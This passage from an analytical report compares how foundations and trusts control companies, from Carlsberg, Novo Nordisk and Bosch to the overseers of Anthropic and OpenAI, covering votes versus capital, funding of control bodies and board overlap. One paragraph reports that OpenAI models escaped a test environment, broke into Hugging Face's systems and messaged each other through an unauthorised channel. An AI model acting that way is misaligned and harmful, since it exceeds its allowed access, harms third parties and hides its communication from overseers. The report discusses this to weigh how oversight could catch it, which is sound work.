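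At Carlsberg those researchers also have some influence over who sits on the foundation's board. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects all five directors from among its own members, one each year for a five-year term. Three-quarters of the foundation's grants in 2025 went to basic research, and two of the five directors count as not independent because they received grants from the foundation within the past five years. The academy's members are therefore close to the people who benefit from the dividend, which gives them a reason to care how the company performs.

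Thomsen reports that companies did no worse financially under self-appointed foundation boards than under boards with members chosen by outsiders, and if anything did slightly better. This weakens the claim that a board must answer to someone to govern well, at least as measured by profit.

### Novo Nordisk: an owner that intervened

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a large financial stake in its companies. In 2025 Novo Nordisk and its smaller sister company Novonesis provided 15.4 billion kroner (about €2.1 billion), nearly three-quarters of the year's total income and investment return at Novo Holdings, the company that manages the foundation's wealth. The foundation awarded 11.8 billion kroner in grants that year. It also had a direct source of information, because Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, sat on Novo Nordisk's board.

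That year Novo Nordisk lost ground in obesity drugs to its American rival Eli Lilly, and by October its shares had fallen 36 percent since January. The board had removed the chief executive in May, after some initial disagreement with the foundation. His successor, Mike Doustdar, began a restructuring that cut thousands of jobs. The foundation then also wanted to replace much of the board. The directors preferred to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025).

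The directors gave way and called a special shareholders' meeting. In a statement that Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) quoted, they cited the foundation's control of most of the votes as one reason. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 14 November that seven directors had left, including the chairman, Helge Lund, and that shareholders had elected four new ones. The new chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and had chaired the foundation since 2018. He kept the foundation post and said he would chair the company for two or three years. One nominee withdrew before the vote, and the foundation left it to the new board to find two further candidates.

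These events are good evidence that foundations are not always passive owners. The foundation installed a new chairman less than four weeks after the public announcement. At an ordinary company with scattered shareholders, the same change might have taken a long campaign by an activist investor.

The role of ownership is harder to establish. The foundation won because it had 77 percent of the votes, and it would have won even if it had owned no capital. Its stake may explain why it wanted to act, but Bosch's trust has almost no capital, and Bosch still made deep cuts when its profit fell. The timing also reflects poorly on the foundation. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership* reported that Sørensen told investors the old board had been slow to recognise changes in the American market. But the foundation had a majority of the votes while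 that board was in office, and Kutay sat on the board.

Investors were uneasy about the method. BioSpace quoted an analyst who called it "a bit of a coup". Sørensen rejected the word "coup" but added that the foundation did not want this kind of governance in future. *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* (Kongskov, 2026) reports that Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, thinks the affair could damage international investors' view of Danish foundations that own listed companies. Owners of the other 72 percent of Novo Nordisk's capital had seen that they could not have stopped the change. But their controlling shareholder had lost money along with them, which would not be true for investors in a company controlled by a body like Bosch's trust.

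### Carlsberg: the same shares, used differently

The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled its brewery since the 1880s. It received 1,074 million kroner (about €144 million) in dividends from Carlsberg in 2025 and had to pass 374 million of that to a sister foundation. The foundation acknowledges in its annual report that it depends on these dividends, although it also has 11.6 billion kroner in other investments.

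The Carlsberg Foundation's stake in Carlsberg is worth far more than one year's dividend. A rise in the share price during 2025 lifted the value of the foundation's subsidiaries from 32 to 37 billion kroner. A fall of the same size would have meant a loss equal to about five years' grants. Supporters of unified ownership think this valuation dependence is useful because the board can use the share price to assess the company independently of its managers.

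All five of the foundation's directors are professors, including a biochemist, a nanoscientist and a scholar who sits on the board of an Egyptological research fund. Two of them sit on Carlsberg's board, one as deputy chair, and the whole foundation board talks regularly with the company's management. The foundation's policy is to influence the company through dialogue and leave management to the company. Majken Schultz, who chairs the foundation, told Kongskov that the Novo affair had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction. She also said the foundation must understand the market and have the right advisers ready for a crisis.

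The two foundations have nearly identical shares of votes and capital, but their leaders have opposite ideas about how to use them. The size of a foundation's stake evidently does not fully determine how its leaders want to use it.

Carlsberg has also moved towards separation. From 1970 the foundation had to own at least 51 percent of the capital. In 2007 it asked the Danish authorities to lower this to just over 25 percent, as long as it kept 51 percent of the votes, so that Carlsberg could double its share capital, according to GlobeNewswire's *Carlsberg Foundation applies for approval to amend charter* (2007). A 51 percent stake would fall to 25.5 percent if the foundation bought none of the new shares. In 2013 the foundation dropped the minimum for capital and kept only the rule about votes, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Our charter*.

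A foundation that insists on owning most of a company must either find money for every large share issue or limit the company's growth. The Carlsberg Foundation is one of the oldest examples of unified ownership, but it chose to let its share of the capital fall while protecting its votes, so its charter guarantees only voting control.

### How foundation-owned companies perform

If ownerless control were as bad as simple agency theory predicts, foundation-owned companies should perform visibly worse than others. Thomsen's review covers several studies that test this prediction. Most compare foundation-owned companies with family-owned or investor-owned ones, controlling for size and industry.

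| Sample | Result for foundation-owned companies |
|---|---|
| Large non-financial Danish companies, 1982–92 | no significant difference in profitability or sales growth, and steadier earnings |
| 171 companies listed in Copenhagen, 20 of them foundation-controlled, 1996–99 | similar stock returns after allowing for risk, and similar market value relative to assets |
| All Danish foundation-owned companies, 2000–12 | sales growth of 4.8% a year against 6.7%; lower return on assets overall, but higher among large companies |
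| Danish companies that changed to foundation ownership, against similar ones that did not | no significant effect on performance |
| 26 listed Swedish companies in which foundations owned over 20% | better returns on new investment than under scattered ownership, and about the same as under other large owners |

The study of companies that changed owners has the best design because it compares the same companies before and after the change. It found neither the harm that agency theory predicts nor the benefit that supporters of foundations might hope for, but there may have been too few ownership changes to detect a modest effect.

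The comparisons of profitability are biased in favour of foundations. Hansmann and Thomsen note that foreign buyers often take over highly profitable Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and the sample. Foundations can refuse to sell, so their best companies stay in the sample. A foundation short of capital may also invest only in its most profitable projects, which raises its average return even if it passes up other worthwhile projects.

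Foundations do seem to be longer-term owners than others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. Equity financed 52 percent of assets in the foundation-owned companies and 42 percent in the rest. After adjusting for size, profit and industry, the gap was 11 percentage points, or 6 when the comparison included only family-owned companies. Managers also left foundation-owned companies less often. However, on an index of long-term behaviour from 0 to 1, foundation-owned companies scored only slightly higher than the others, at 0.48 compared with 0.46.

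Thomsen and colleagues estimated that foundation-owned companies had a 30 percent chance of surviving beyond the age of 40, compared with 10 percent for other companies. Much of that gap may come from the way foundations acquire companies. Founders typically give their shares away about thirty years after starting the business, so companies that failed early could not become foundation-owned. To account for this, the researchers also looked only at companies that had reached 30. By the age of 60, 80 percent of the ordinary companies had gone, compared with 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones.

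Foundation-owned companies may also earn good profits because founders give foundations their sturdiest companies. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt this explanation, since half the companies in their sample had been under foundations for more than fifty years, and any initial advantage should have faded by then. Thomsen and colleagues are more cautious about their own results, because they think it very likely that founders who already take a long view choose foundation ownership.

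### The German results

German studies are less favourable. Draheim and Franke matched foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industry. Thomsen reports that the foundation-owned companies had a lower return on assets, though not significantly so, and a significantly lower return on equity. Some of that gap comes from cautious borrowing, since a company with less debt usually earns less on each euro of equity. Draheim and Franke (2017) also found in *Foundation owned firms* that these companies used more labour than matched ones. An investor might call that an agency cost, but the employees would probably disagree, and so might a founder who had listed their welfare among the foundation's purposes.

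Investors seem to prefer less foundation ownership. Achleitner and colleagues studied 52 announcements of changes in foundations' stakes in listed German companies. Share prices rose on the 22 announcements of a reduction but did not fall significantly on the 30 announcements of an increase. The rise may mean that investors expected better management, or merely that they thought a takeover had become more likely.

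Block and Hosseini, two members of that research team, survey the field in *Stiftungsunternehmen als hybride Organisationen*. They conclude that foundation-owned companies perform no worse than others, despite conflicts that ought to hold them back. One is between a charity's need for a steady dividend and its company's need to save cash, which Kögel and Berg wanted to avoid. Block and Hosseini also warn that people from charities may lack the business knowledge to supervise a company, though they can pay for outside expertise.

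### Does the size of the stake matter?

These comparisons set foundation ownership against other kinds of ownership, so none of them tests whether a founder would do better with Bosch's arrangement or Carlsberg's. A direct test would compare foundations that have both votes and capital with control bodies that have only votes, but there are few vote-only bodies.

Hansmann and Thomsen's study of 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 was mainly about how far foundation boards should stand apart from company boards. In every company the foundation had more than half the votes, but its share of the capital varied, sometimes because its shares carried extra votes. Return on assets averaged about 5 percent and was highest where the foundation owned between 50 and 75 percent of the capital.

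This pattern partly fits the wedge argument. A foundation with less than half the capital and more than half the votes must have a wedge, and the best results came from companies whose foundations held more than half the capital. But if a larger stake always improved monitoring, foundations that owned all the capital should have done best, and they did not. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a sizeable group of outside shareholders puts useful pressure on the foundation. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since profitable companies attract outside investors more easily. These results also don't show what happens when whoever holds voting control has almost no economic stake, as at Bosch.

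Thomsen reports that institutional investors have refused to buy new issues of low-vote shares in recent decades, so foundation-owned companies have stopped offering them. This shows that investors dislike the gap between votes and ownership, but not that companies with such a gap are worse run.

Experience with banks suggests that ownership structure matters less than how well the people running a bank are monitored. From 1988, Denmark let savings associations become foundation-controlled companies. Of the 17 that did, only 6 survived to 2009, even though their foundations held both votes and ownership. Critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors. In Norway, savings banks with no owners earned 0.88 percent on their assets between 1985 and 2002, while commercial banks with shareholders earned 0.32 percent. The savings banks' boards were still accountable, because depositors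 and other interested groups chose the representatives who elected them.

### The separationists' reply

Hansmann and Thomsen's explanation for the Danish results should encourage people who favour separation. They reject monopoly, tax advantages, creditors' supervision and directors' career ambitions, and suggest instead that foundation directors identify with the founder and want to keep his company successful. If that is why the directors work hard, Bosch's partners could do so for the same reason, and the foundation's stake may matter less than agency theory implies.

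Defenders of separation mainly reply that agency theory counts any decision that lowers the company's value as a loss, which is reasonable when the controller's task is to make the company valuable. But an overseer may exist to accept lower profit for the sake of a mission. Suppose that delaying a risky product would cost the company €100 million. A foundation with 28 percent of the capital would lose €28 million by insisting on the delay, while a body with no capital would lose nothing. Separating votes from capital therefore makes it easier for an overseer to put the mission first, for the same reason that it makes it easier to waste other people's money.

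Research on incentives gives this reply some support. Hansmann and Thomsen cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Paying people for the measurable tasks leads them to neglect the others, so a fixed wage can work better if they care about the job for its own sake. An overseer's position is similar, because a stake in the company rewards the overseer for profit, which appears in the accounts every quarter, but not for harms the company avoided, which don't appear there.

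The Novo Nordisk Foundation's actions in 2025 fit this worry. It used its power to replace a board that had lost ground to a competitor, and gave Sørensen the task of "regaining the company's growth momentum". This is consistent with its stated vision of improving people's health and the sustainability of society and the planet, since better sales of a useful drug may improve health and certainly pay for grants. But it doesn't show whether the foundation would use the same power to make Novo Nordisk earn less. The OpenAI Foundation, which also combines control with a large stake, may one day have to make that choice about OpenAI.

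Supporters of unified ownership can reasonably reply that a body with no stake in profits has one less reason to neglect the mission, but no added reason to pursue it. Neglect of a mission is also harder to detect than neglect of profits, which eventually shows in a company's accounts and share price. Outsiders may not notice that directors are neglecting a mission until the harm has happened. A body with no stake therefore needs people who care about the mission and some outside check on whether they are doing their job. It also needs someone to pay for its staff and expert advice.

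## Who pays the body that holds the votes

Whoever pays a control body's members, staff and advisers gains influence over it. A founder who removes the body's economic rights can therefore make it depend on the company's valuation again through its budget.

A body that holds votes is better placed to secure funding than an ordinary watchdog, because it can replace directors who refuse it money. But dismissing a board is a drastic response to a rejected request for two more analysts, and a body with too few analysts may not realize what it is overlooking.

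### Four sources of money

The simplest arrangement is for the company to pay the control body's costs each year. Managers draft the budget and directors approve it, so they can cut off the money within a year. The control body can lose funding even if nobody is hostile to it. In a bad year the company cuts every department's budget, so the control body loses staff just when managers are most tempted to take risks.

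A contract can instead oblige the company to supply staff, legal help or access to its systems. The company can't cancel this support in its next budget, but it can delay it or dispute what the contract covers. If the only remedy is a lawsuit, help that the control body needed before a product launch may arrive long after it. The staff the company lends also remain its employees, and their promotions may depend on the managers they are checking.

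With an endowment, the founder or the company gives the control body a lump sum, and the body funds itself from the returns. The money has to be invested elsewhere, since an endowment of the company's own shares would make the body depend on the company's valuation again. If the gift is irrevocable, nobody outside can cut off this income. The drawback is that this also protects a lazy or incompetent control body.

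Members who are rich, retired or employed elsewhere can also serve without pay, as about a tenth of the directors did in Hansmann and Thomsen's study of Danish foundations. The company then can't pressure them by threatening to cut their fees. But few people can afford to work unpaid for long, those who can may have large investments of their own, and most will give the job only a few days a month. The body also still needs money to pay a staff.

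| Source of money | Who can cut it off | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Company's annual budget | the company's managers and directors | at the next budget, or sooner |
| Contractual right to services | the company, by refusing or delaying | at once, until a court or an agreed decision-maker steps in |
| Endowment invested elsewhere | nobody outside the control body | only losses or rising costs can exhaust it |
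| Unpaid service | the members, by resigning | at once |

### Bosch's trust and the Dutch trust offices

Bosch's trust might earn about €29,000 a year from its shares, too little to employ one experienced lawyer. The partners, Bosch or someone else must pay any costs above that amount. Several partners also sit on Bosch's supervisory board, and the company pays any fee for that role.

A partner who receives a fee from the company has a reason to keep the seat, but no reason to want a higher share price. This does little harm at Bosch, because the trust's task is to keep the company in business, and a healthy company can keep paying the fee. The fee would be a more serious problem if the trust had to stop Bosch from selling something profitable.

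A Dutch trust office that passes on the whole dividend has nothing left for its own costs. It can charge the receipt-holders by deducting a fee from the dividend, or it can bill the company. A fee deducted from the dividend is unreliable in a crisis. Triodos Bank, for example, paid no final dividend for 2024, when its trust office was dealing with angry receipt-holders. If the company pays, its managers gain some leverage over the office that votes on their appointment, which investors worried about entrenchment would especially dislike.

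### The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, finances its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it does not pay the Board's bills directly. The Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. It holds no shares in Meta and appoints none of the company's directors, so it could not retaliate if Meta stopped funding it. The trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026) gives the trustees the power to pay the trust's expenses, hire help and form companies.

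Irrevocability protects only the money already in the trust. If a trust held enough for three years and the company declined to add more, the board it financed could criticise the company freely during that time, but its members would know that the company's decision about the next payment was approaching. The arrangement works like an endowment only if the first payment is large enough to last.

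An earlier amendment, published by the Oversight Board (2023), commits anyone who funds the trust, and their platforms, to intending to follow the Board's decisions on individual posts. The Board's money is therefore protected, but its power depends on a promise. Anthropic's trust has the reverse problem, since its power comes from a share but its income must come from another source.

### Anthropic's trustees

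Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The trust's Class T share has no economic rights, and the trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stated when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment.

Anthropic's explanation of the arrangement, *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, notes that directors often receive shares, which aligns their interests with those of stockholders. The ban on equity matters because a trustee paid in shares would lose money by voting for directors who slowed the company down. A fixed cash fee avoids this, but the trustee still has something to lose if the company controls the fee.

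Anthropic, an outside donor or the trustees themselves must pay for any fees and advisers. How secure that money is depends on whether the payer has a binding obligation or decides each year. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's terms. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to its S-1, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

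All four trustees in October 2026 had prominent posts elsewhere. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists Stubbs and Bernanke alongside Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. People with such careers probably don't need a trustee's fee, so they have some of the independence of unpaid members, but they also have little spare time.

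The trustees also need technical help. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". An astrophysicist can follow a technical argument, and Fontaine knows national security, but neither job involves testing AI models. If the trustees have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers to explain a model's dangers, the company's briefings influence them more than a fee could.

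A company can also reward an overseer later or indirectly. In August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. His move shows that a trustee can go on to a senior job at the company, though it doesn't show that he was lenient as a trustee. A waiting period of several years between the two roles would reduce the temptation for trustees to be lenient in the hope of a job.

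Grants could also link trustees to Anthropic's finances. Kahn reports that Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, separate from the trust, that would give to philanthropic organisations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters article, gives the company's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion, so the fund could start with about $75 billion. Shah and Fontaine, both trustees, run nonprofits. A grant to either organisation would give a trustee a reason to value Anthropic's goodwill, and the size of such grants would depend on Anthropic's share price. The fund could avoid this by refusing applications from trustees' employers.

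### OpenAI's promise of free services

The OpenAI Foundation has a written right to support from the company it controls. California's Attorney General, who supervises charities there, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 in return for a list of commitments, set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Paragraph 13 requires a "Support and Services Agreement" under which the company must provide, free of charge, whatever the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. This can include employees, day-to-day support, AI models and access to advanced research.

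The company cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. For example, if the Foundation asked for ten engineers for three months to examine a new model and the company offered only three engineers, the board could decide that the mission required ten, and the company would have to supply them. On paper, this removes the main weakness of a right to services, because the Foundation does not have to wait for a judge to decide how much help it gets.

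In practice, the right depends on the board's willingness to use it, and in September 2026 all but one of its members also sat on the company's board. The engineers would also return to jobs at the company after their three months. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their duties to the mission, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

The Foundation needs this help mainly for its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model. Under the memorandum, the committee's chair has the right to attend the company's board meetings and receive the information sent to the directors. The chair can see from this what managers have reported to the board, but someone still has to check whether the reports are complete.

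In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, reviewed OpenAI's compliance. It found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee consisted of part-time board members, and the Foundation had no chief executive. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, and the ones it had announced worked on grants and general operations. The services agreement was not public.

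The lack of evidence that the committee has staff does not show that it has none, because the company might have been lending it staff under the unpublished agreement. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said in court that the Foundation had no staff doing AI safety research, and called it a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body whose committee can stop the company from releasing a model, but the question was about research, so his answer leaves open whether anyone assists the committee.

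The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said nobody had pushed back. A part-time committee can evidently do useful work when the company brings it a model to review before release.

Problems that arise earlier are harder for such a committee to see. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May. In late June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee.

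A permanent oversight employee with access to the logs might have raised the alarm in June, when there was a specific decision to question. That is far from certain, since OpenAI's staff saw the messages in May and missed their significance. But a committee without staff has little chance of questioning such a decision unless managers report it.

The Foundation has enough money to hire oversight staff, so if it has none, that is because it has other priorities. Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion, and the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026. It could hire its own experts and use the services agreement only for access to the company's systems.

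Another clause in the memorandum offers a better way to pay for expertise. The Attorney General may hire outside experts to review certain major changes, such as a sale of control, a new mission or a reduction in the Foundation's rights. The Foundation must reimburse the reasonable cost, but it doesn't choose the experts or set their instructions. The clause covers only those changes. An AI company could accept the same terms for safety reviews and pay for experts chosen by the overseer.

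### What an expert staff would cost

The budget below is for an overseer with five members and twelve employees. Every figure is an assumption for illustration. The salary figures include taxes and benefits.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers | 6 at $800,000 | $4.8m |
| Lawyers and policy analysts | 4 at $400,000 | $1.6m |
| Administrators | 2 at $300,000 | $0.6m |
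| Members' fees | 5 at $100,000 | $0.5m |
| Outside lawyers and expert reviews | fixed sum | $1.5m |
| Offices, security and computing | fixed sum | $1.0m |
| Total | | $10.0m |

An overseer that spends $10 million a year and draws 4 percent of its endowment annually needs an endowment of $250 million. That is about one six-thousandth of Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The endowment would take 0.2 percent of the money on hand, and the overseer's annual budget equals about 80 minutes of revenue. That budget is also 1 percent of what the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend in a year.

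Salaries are the least certain assumption, because AI companies compete fiercely for the same researchers. Even if the budget were five times larger, the endowment would be $1.25 billion, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's expected valuation. An AI company of this size can easily afford an independent staff for its overseer.

Rising costs threaten the endowment more than the initial price does. If its investments earned 7 percent a year and the budget grew by 3 percent, a 4 percent draw would be sustainable. If the budget grew by 10 percent a year, the money would run out after about twenty years, and the overseer would have to ask the company for more. The trustees would also need to choose the investments carefully, since an ordinary stock-market fund may hold shares in the company, its suppliers or its rivals.

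An endowment could pay for researchers, but only the company could give them the access they need to unreleased models, training records and the employees who understand them. An overseer of an AI company therefore needs a contractual right of access like OpenAI's, even if it has ample money of its own.

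## When the controllers also run the company

A control body can find out what is happening inside a company by placing its own members on the company's board. As directors, they receive the board's papers and can question the managers in person. They can also act quickly when the control body wants a change, because they do not have to persuade a separate group to make it.

The objection is that these members share responsibility for decisions the control body has to judge. Suppose a company's board approves a risky product, and the control body must later decide whether the board was careless. If most of the control body's members sat on that board and voted for the product, they would be judging their own decision. A founder gains little from separating votes from dividends if the same few people make decisions and then review them.

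Some foundations compromise by allowing a limited overlap in roles. At Zeiss, only the chairman of the council that votes the shares sits on the companies' supervisory boards. The Schwarz Group goes much further, with the same person leading both its trust company and the business.

### Bosch's partners on the supervisory board

According to Kögel and Berg, five of the ten partners who controlled Bosch's votes through its trust in 2011 also sat on the company's supervisory board, and one of the five, a general partner in the trust (it had two), chaired the board. Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, who now heads both the trust and the board, was Bosch's finance chief until 2021.

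German law bars anyone from sitting on a company's supervisory board and its executive board at once, so the trust's partners supervise Bosch without managing it. If the supervisory board were too patient with a failing chief executive, the trust would have the votes to replace the shareholders' representatives on that board. But in 2011, five of the trust's ten partners were on the board. If each partner had one vote and those five voted together, the other five could not outvote them.

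The overlap between the trust and the supervisory board may since have shrunk slightly. Renate Köcher, who runs a polling institute, left both in March 2025. Gerd Chrzanowski of the Schwarz Group replaced her on the trust, and Martina Merz, who had spent about fifteen years as a manager at Bosch, replaced her on the supervisory board. Chrzanowski left a year later and was replaced by Alexander Birken, the supervisory board chairman of the Otto Group, a German retailer. Bosch did not mention Birken also joining its own supervisory board.

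Neither Chrzanowski nor Birken made his career at Bosch, so the trust does recruit outsiders. The two announcements name only Asenkerschbaumer and the people who joined or left, so they don't show how many of the other eight partners are former Bosch executives.

Overlap between the trust and the supervisory board does limited harm at Bosch, as do the partners' fees. The two bodies have much the same goals, so a partner who sits on both rarely has to choose between them.

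### A tax rule that applies only to the charity

German tax law discourages charities from sharing leaders with the companies they own. If the same people lead both, the tax authorities assume that the charity continually influences the company's day-to-day management. The charity then risks losing the tax-free treatment of the dividends it receives, and possibly its entire tax exemption.

Lawyers disagree about how much the leadership of a charity and its company can overlap before it causes trouble. Some think a single shared person is enough, while others think the two leaderships would have to be identical. Kögel and Berg argue that one person cannot exert that kind of influence, but they advise charities not to share a majority of their leaders with the company.

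The trust has no tax exemption to lose, so its partners can sit on the supervisory board without this risk. The rule therefore separates the charity from the company's managers, but not the vote-holders from the people they supervise. Its purpose is to stop charities from running businesses tax-free rather than to ensure independent oversight. The tax authorities worry that a charity will have too much influence over a company, while critics of overlap are concerned about the company's influence over its controllers.

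### Managerial distance in Denmark

The best statistical evidence on overlap comes from Denmark, where foundations differ greatly in how closely they are tied to their companies. Hansmann and Thomsen describe two extremes. Some foundations have the same directors as the company and no staff or office of their own. The only difference is that the directors sometimes announce they are acting for the foundation. Other foundations control several companies, share no directors with them, employ their own staff in separate offices, and let outside investors trade some of the companies' shares on a stock exchange.

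An early version of the paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, calls this difference "managerial distance". The 2018 version renames the measure the Foundation Governance Index, which combines six features, including how far the two boards differ and how much of the company outsiders own. A higher score means the foundation's directors are further from the company's daily business and better placed to judge its results as an owner would.

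Hansmann and Thomsen chose the 110 foundations with larger companies from about 1,100. They compared each foundation's score with its company's return on assets, meaning profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns. The companies of more distant foundations earned higher returns between 2003 and 2008, a statistically significant association.

Hansmann and Thomsen offer two explanations. Managers may find it harder to win over a distant board, so the board judges them more objectively. Or a clearly separate role may lead directors to identify more strongly with the founder, which is how Hansmann and Thomsen prefer to explain the success of foundation-owned companies in general. They acknowledge that they cannot clearly separate the two explanations with their data.

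They also cite a study of multinational companies by Carlin, Charlton and Mayer that supports the same conclusion. Subsidiaries earned better returns on their investments when they were geographically further from the parent company and when outsiders owned more of their shares.

None of this proves that distance causes higher profit. Hansmann and Thomsen compare foundations with each other, which avoids comparing them with very different owners. They also think the differences between foundations are mostly unrelated to how well the companies were doing. But a profitable company's foundation can better afford its own staff or a second company, so some of the association could come from profit increasing distance.

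The index also combines board overlap with several other features, so it does not isolate the effect of separate boards. A foundation with separate boards and no outside shareholders might do no better than one that shares directors with its company. The earlier version of the paper predicted that distance from the company would help only "within limits", which makes sense because directors with no contact with a company would not know enough to supervise it.

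A more basic limit for an overseer with a mission is that the study measures profit. It suggests that separate directors may be better at making a company more profitable, but it cannot show that they would be better at making it give up profit for its mission. The second explanation gives some reason for hope that what works for a brewery might also work for a safety mission, if a separate role makes directors identify with the purpose in the founder's charter.

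### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. OpenAI's *Our structure* says this overlap would help the mission and commercial success advance together and "avoid fragmented governance".

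That reason deserves some weight, because two boards with different members could give managers conflicting instructions or spend weeks arguing while a competitor released its next model. The company and the Foundation also have the same mission on paper. On safety and security, the memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the company's board to consider only the mission and to ignore stockholders' financial interests. A director who sits on both boards therefore has the same legal duty in both seats when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

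But that rule does not cover every decision that matters to the mission. If the Foundation wanted more of the company's engineers, or the company wanted to sell new shares on terms that hurt the Foundation, directors on both boards would have obligations to both sides. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it treats as safety and security matters. Even where directors have the same legal duty on both boards, those who have already approved a release may not want to conclude that they were wrong.

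OpenAI also differs from Bosch in that its chief executive, Sam Altman, sits on both boards. He has a vote in the Foundation, which is meant to oversee the company he runs. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of a coalition that monitors OpenAI, as saying there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest here".

### The second Foundation-only director

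The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted most of the overlap between the two boards, but required a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board by 28 October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation met this requirement about seven weeks early, on 9 September, by appointing Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend. He also joined the Foundation's safety committee, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

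OpenAI had also added two directors to both boards in July, so the number of shared directors rose over the year.

| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Foundation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Late July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Mid-September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

The two states worded the requirement differently. Delaware requires only that two Foundation directors stay off the company's board, according to its Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and Christiano's appointment plainly satisfies that. Under California's memorandum, at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter will serve only on the Foundation's board. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in 2025, and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Moving an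 existing director would have removed a shared seat, which appointing a new one did not do. But "current" could also mean a director at the time of the deadline, which Christiano was.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent. The makeup of the Foundation's board supports this view. If the board decides by simple majority, removing a director of the company takes six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need support from four people who also sit on the company's board.

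Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since tested advanced models for the US government, so he can question the company's technical claims without holding a seat on its board. His appointment weakens the claim that only people on the company's board can know enough to oversee it. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and asked the public to judge OpenAI by results that outsiders can verify.

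### Directors whose companies are customers

The two directors who joined both boards in July were David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their arrival with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both directors run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

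Being a customer of OpenAI is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than owning its shares. Vélez and Vince might want cheap, early access to new models for their banks, so a safety delay could be inconvenient for them. But a bank suffers badly if a model leaks data or makes costly mistakes, which gives its chief executive a reason to want careful testing. A director whose company is a customer still has something to lose by annoying OpenAI's managers.

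Other directors have closer business ties. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* lists that tie and a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares.

The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. But the company's board decides which directors qualify as independent. Because nine people sit on both boards, the Foundation has no separate group to check that decision.

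Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in the duties of each role. This can help them recognise a conflict, but they still hold both positions.

### Rules that would reduce overlap

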